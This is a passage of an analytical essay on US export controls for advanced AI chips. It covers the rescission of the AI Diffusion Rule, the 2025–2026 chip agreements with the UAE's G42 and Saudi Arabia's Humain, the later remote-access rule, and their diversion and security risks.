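A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a model broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. DeepSeek said that training V3, a closely related model, had cost only $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that a country could do without huge numbers of advanced chips. The law professor Angela Zhang argued that American restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to become more efficient.

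Allen replied that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it or the cost of serving users afterwards. He argued that American and Chinese companies had all been pursuing efficiency long before the controls because it saved them money. He also thought China might already have been ahead in AI if it had been free to buy chips, which is plausible but impossible to test.

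DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of a year. Allen considered this credible because many of the company's techniques were designed to work around the H800's slow connections to other chips. So V3 is weak evidence about what Chinese companies can do when controls keep the best chips out. It is better evidence that the government acted slowly, since former officials told Allen they knew by December 2022 that the first controls had failed to stop such sales, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023.

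### Conflicting aims, central planning and secrecy

Harithas criticised the rule for having conflicting aims. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed three: controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with other countries. A single cap on chip exports cannot easily serve all three. A high cap allows more sales of American chips, but it leaves more chips to guard and removes a government's reason to offer anything in return for a larger allowance. Washington has more to bargain with if the cap is low, but buyers then have a reason to turn to Huawei.

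The reply to this is that any licensing system has to make the same trade-offs. Under the older system, officials made them case by case and in private, which the Emiratis had complained about. The Diffusion Rule at least put numbers on them. That is a fair defence of a written rule, but it does not show that 50,000 was the right number for both Switzerland and Yemen.

A critique from the Brookings Institution objected that BIS was trying to centrally plan the world's computing. This is partly right, because BIS based its ceilings and schedules on guesses about how fast AI would develop. But it let companies decide who bought what below those limits, and it put no ceiling on Tier 1. The objection is fairest for a large Tier 2 country with plenty of electricity, whose growth would have depended on an American official's forecast.

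Senator Ted Cruz said the rule would "crush American semiconductor leadership" and that officials had drafted it in secrecy, without input from Congress or American companies. When Schwartz asked whether this was true, Allen said he didn't think so, but his reasons were all about Huawei's weakness and didn't address the secrecy. Earlier in the episode, he had said companies complained that they got ten days to comment on a very complicated policy and needed months. Cruz therefore had a point about the process, because companies had some input but hardly enough for a regulation of this size.

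### "Overly complex, overly bureaucratic"

Export Compliance Daily reported that on 7 May a BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The formal announcement came in two versions. A document dated 12 May said BIS had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, while the web page of 13 May said BIS had "announced" one.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons for ending the rule: its requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason was serious because many NATO members were in Tier 2. Apart from new guidance for companies, the announcement did not explain how BIS would stop diversion through Tier 2 countries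 without the rule.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, explained some of the reasoning in Riyadh, where President Trump was beginning a tour of the Gulf. Reuters reported his view that the United States could manage the security risks without stopping its chips from spreading worldwide. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the administration was negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought diplomatic concerns were an important factor in the reversal.

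FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) criticized the rule as too rigid for American allies and partners, but noted that the administration had not proposed a clear alternative.

Allen discussed the rescission on 14 May in an episode of his podcast, The AI Policy Podcast, titled *The AI Diffusion Rule is Rescinded, AI Executives Testify Before Congress* (2025). The episode listing shows a segment of more than 18 minutes on the topic but does not include his opinion. His support for the rule in January is not evidence of what he thought of its end.

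### A legal threat to Huawei's customers

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One covered how to spot diversion, and another warned companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), was aimed at Huawei's customers. General Prohibition 10 forbids people from dealing in goods they know are connected with a breach of US export rules. BIS said Chinese companies had probably developed or made their advanced AI chips in breach of those rules, so anyone using the chips risked enforcement action. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as the models BIS named.

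Allen's March report helps explain the legal theory. He wrote that TSMC's dies had reached Huawei in violation of US controls, and that SMIC's use of American equipment to make seven-nanometre chips was already illegal.

At first, BIS's press release applied the warning to Huawei chips anywhere in the world. The bureau later removed that wording but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). China's government called the guidance an attempt to ban Chinese chips worldwide. If officials had believed Allen's January answer, they would have had little need for the warning, because buyers would have had no Huawei chips to choose. The Trump administration evidently thought Huawei might find customers abroad, and it made Chinese chips legally risky to use while removing the limits on American ones.

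### What stayed in force

The rule stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The finding made little practical difference to exporters, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

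BIS did not issue the promised replacement. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS had still not formally repealed the old rule by the middle of the year.

The chip controls from before 2025 still applied, but the way BIS dropped the rule caused confusion about one of them. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement into a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, companies asked whether the older one had gone too.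 The answer affected Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that such subsidiaries might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licences.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the rescission, that the 2023 requirement had been in place all along. But BIS (2026) also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, blamed the gap on the policy of non-enforcement. Dropping the rule before writing a replacement had weakened the part of the policy that both administrations said they cared about most, keeping the chips from China.

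For exports to countries not under an arms embargo, the October 2023 system applied again. Exporters could ship chips to Portugal, Switzerland or India without a licence, unless the buyer had a parent company in a country such as China. By CSET's count, more than 40 countries remained under export controls, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Chips sent to those two countries still needed licences, so American officials could again set the terms one deal at a time.

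## The Gulf agreements since May 2025: terms, security conditions and diversion risks

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42's executives had given Allen and his co-authors the same figure as an ambition seven months earlier. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, wrote that the campus would be the largest such site outside the United States once finished. The campus centres on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies.

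Press reports that month described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, the AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's first announced purchase was 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, and by November the company was talking about 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years.

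The table compares these promises with the limits in the dropped Diffusion Rule and with what the Commerce Department approved. It assumes that all the new chips are GB300s and counts each as about 3.8 H100s, the rate Harithas worked out in January 2025.

| Quantity | Status | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | dropped with the rule | about 50,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | dropped with the rule | about 320,000 |
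| UAE, 500,000 chips a year | reported, preliminary | about 1.9 million a year |
| G42's share, 100,000 chips a year | reported, preliminary | about 380,000 a year |
| Humain, 600,000 chips over three years | company plan | about 2.3 million |
| G42, up to 35,000 GB300s | approved November 2025 | about 133,000 |
| Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s | approved November 2025 | about 133,000 |

Even if each chip counted as a single H100, one year of imports to the UAE would have been ten times the three-year Tier 2 ceiling. With GB300s it would have been nearly forty times. These multiples exaggerate the change, because American companies would have owned most of the chips, and the old rule gave them separate allowances based on their worldwide fleets. For G42, the fairer comparison is with the national validated end user limit, which 100,000 GB300s would have exceeded within a year. The conversion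 rate also somewhat overstates the advantage of newer chips, because it includes their speed at low-precision arithmetic, which helps more with running models than with training them.

### The licences came slowly

The agreements did not themselves authorise any chip shipments, because every sale to either country still needed a licence. In October 2025 the Commerce Department issued licences for American operators in the UAE. It did not approve purchases by G42 and Humain until 19 November, when its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the two companies had to share that number, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported it as 35,000 each.

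That was about a third more computing than G42 could have held at the end of 2025 as a national validated end user, if it had qualified. So in its first months, the new policy gave G42 little more than the old rule might have. Deliveries were even slower. Before July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security, while Humain had at least some of its chips by December 2025.

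Officials had several reasons to hold back. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's relations with China. The Diffusion Rule was supposed to end this slow, case-by-case bargaining.

Private bargaining also invites suspicion. Just Security noted that before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the investment secured the approvals. But nobody outside the talks could check the approvals against a published standard, so the government had no easy way to dispel the suspicion.

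### Why sell to the Gulf at all?

American operators were to receive about four fifths of the UAE's chips. An American company that breaks export rules in Abu Dhabi can face penalties in the United States, and it has its own reasons to keep Chinese customers and thieves away from its best models. Allen, Georgia Adamson and their co-authors had made a similar distinction in January 2025, when they supported Microsoft's projects but were wary of G42's own. By that test, most of the reported agreement was acceptable. But the fifth of the chips going to G42 would still have given it, in one year, about four times the computing power of the three sites it was building for Microsoft.

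Gulf money is another attraction. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. The UAE can also fund and power data centres that American companies would struggle to connect to the grid at home. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman called the approvals part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy" and valued them as a regulatory precedent for later AI deals.

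The war with Iran damaged the economic case for building data centres in the Gulf, where speed and cheap construction had been two of the main attractions. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still down in July. Contributors to Just Security modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. On those assumptions, which they considered fairly conservative, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

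G42 had already removed its Chinese equipment to get American chips, and if Washington had then refused to supply them, other governments would have had little reason to make the same choice. This is a good argument for honouring the bargain, but it is much less useful for deciding how generous the terms should be. If Huawei could offer the Gulf only a limited number of inferior chips, as Allen's figures from early 2025 suggest, the UAE had no better supplier and Washington could have asked for more in return.

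### Allen at the Senate

On 2 December 2025, thirteen days after the approvals, Allen testified before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. His written testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), defended controls on selling AI chips, and above all the machines that make them, to China. It did not discuss either Gulf deal.

Allen was answering two common objections to export controls: that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research, and that controls push China to build its own industry. He replied that China builds its own industry anyway. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both. Tesla trained a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing American technology, with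 more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on this full time.

YMTC is Allen's best example, though it also slightly supports the other side. By his account, the company acted out of fear of future controls after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018. He accepted that the controls had made China want self-sufficiency more, but argued that wanting it is different from achieving it. He also gave the hypothetical example, which he admitted was extreme, of the United States selling China nuclear submarines. China would buy and copy them while still supporting its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve the American lead. The example supports his point about China's intentions, but it doesn't settle how hard chips are to copy, which is the main point in dispute.

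This argument doesn't count directly against selling to the Gulf. China has a chip industry that would try to replace Nvidia whatever Washington did, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable industry, so American sales could plausibly keep them dependent. But the testimony does imply that a leak to China would be more harmful. Allen told the senators that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. If he is right, it matters a great deal who uses a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which could hold about 1.75 million GB300s at the density of the sites approved in November.

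Allen's silence on the Gulf in December is not evidence of approval or objection. His fullest treatment of the region is still the study he wrote with Adamson and others, which is about the UAE, mentions Saudi Arabia only briefly, and came out before either agreement.

Aalok Mehta became director of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center the month before the hearing (CSIS 2025). He also took over the podcast when Allen announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* on 16 April 2026. Allen therefore left before the government made its largest concession to the UAE.

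### July 2026: G42 no longer needs a licence

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences to export advanced chips to the UAE's government and approved companies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, listed G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the companies covered, along with American firms operating in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE joined country group A:5, which includes long-standing NATO allies. Eighteen months earlier, the Diffusion Rule had placed the UAE in Tier 2, along with more than half of NATO's members.

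Freifeld presented the change as a way to strengthen relations with a country increasingly important to Washington's Iran strategy and to bring new business to American technology firms. Just Security's contributors thought it was unclear what the United States had received, since the UAE had apparently made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on China or Russia. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. That would be a substantial return because it would bring G42 under closer American oversight, but the rule took effect before it had happened.

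Officials may have obtained promises in private. If so, the public can't judge them, and the July rule removed the most obvious way of enforcing them. Under the old arrangement, the Commerce Department could hold back the next batch of chips if G42 broke a condition. Now it would have to revoke a status it had already granted, which is a much bigger diplomatic step.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 were approved to buy the same number of chips, under conditions that were publicly described in the same way. From July, G42 no longer had to apply for licences, but Humain still did. Just Security's contributors expected Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.

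### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models

The Commerce Department described the conditions on the November 2025 approvals as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not say what they were. It added that BIS, its export-control bureau, "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may still have been undecided when it announced the approvals.

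A reporting requirement is probably the right tool against smuggling, although the department did not disclose how often the companies had to report or whether inspectors would count the chips. The risk looks fairly low at G42 and Humain. Thirty-five thousand GB300s fill one 100-megawatt data centre, and an owner who quietly sold them would risk losing all its later purchases, a risk the smugglers in Allen's March 2025 report did not face. Since July, though, G42 has been able to buy chips without those reporting conditions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote the UAE study, told Hancock in November 2026 that he expected Nvidia to focus more on end-use checks, but Nvidia would be running those checks on its own sales.

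Remote access is harder to check. The limits on Chinese use of data centres in the UAE lapsed with the licences in July, so for four months a Chinese company could apparently have rented time on G42's newly imported chips without breaching any licence condition. It is not known whether any did.

BIS then closed much of this gap with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. That is well under 1 percent of the computing G42 could buy under its 2025 approval.

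The control also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In one respect the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which let validated companies rent chips to ordinary Chinese firms for running finished models. The new rule depends on the amount of computing, whatever the customer uses it for, but exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

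There are still ways round the rule. BIS counts computing power per data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently rent just under the threshold from each of several unrelated operators. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. Operators have to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a customer with a well-hidden parent might pass. However, BIS has threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE had just gained its favoured status, so this threat is serious if officials are willing to carry it out.

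BIS also restored licence requirements for its older groups of risky countries. Saudi Arabia therefore still needs licences, but the UAE's approved companies apparently do not. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempted American companies that report their shipments. In January 2025 Singapore and the UAE were in the same tier. By the end of 2026 a Singaporean company needed a licence for chips that G42 could buy without one, although Allen and his co-authors had found a credible break with China only at G42, not across the UAE.

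Protection is weakest against the theft of model weights. The November 2025 conditions may have covered the security of weights, but the Commerce Department published no standard comparable to the FedRAMP High requirement in the Diffusion Rule. In July the government lost much of its authority to impose one on G42, and Just Security's contributors warned that this might make weights harder to protect from theft. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on weights, as Morrison Foerster noted. The companies that own the models can still insist on strict security or refuse to install their best models in the Gulf, but neither step would resolve the doubt Allen and his co-authors had raised about commercial data centres everywhere.

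### The Nvidia scandal

The remote-access rule appeared during a crisis at Nvidia. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Jensen Huang Resigns from Nvidia after Affair* (2026) reported that Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who was allegedly also a spy for Beijing. The FBI was examining the relationship, and Nvidia had made the woman's company a partner, but YAC News' *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen* (2026) stressed that nobody had established what Huang knew. The outlet linked the story to Megaspeed, a Singapore company already under scrutiny over whether restricted chips had reached China through it.

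These allegations concern Singapore and China and are not evidence against G42 or Humain. BIS released its rule three days after the resignation, so officials must have been drafting it well before then. The scandal matters to the Gulf mainly because Huang had promoted chip sales to governments in person and knew the region's leaders. Soliman told Hancock that the deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments, though he thought they would lose some momentum. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

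Congress may matter more. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called for several chip-control bills to pass, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. Humain is more exposed than G42 to tighter policy in Washington, at least while the July rule stands. In October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting before the end of the year. The chips might fit within its existing approval for 35,000, depending on how many it has already bought. The larger deployments it plans from mid-2027 will almost certainly need new licences.
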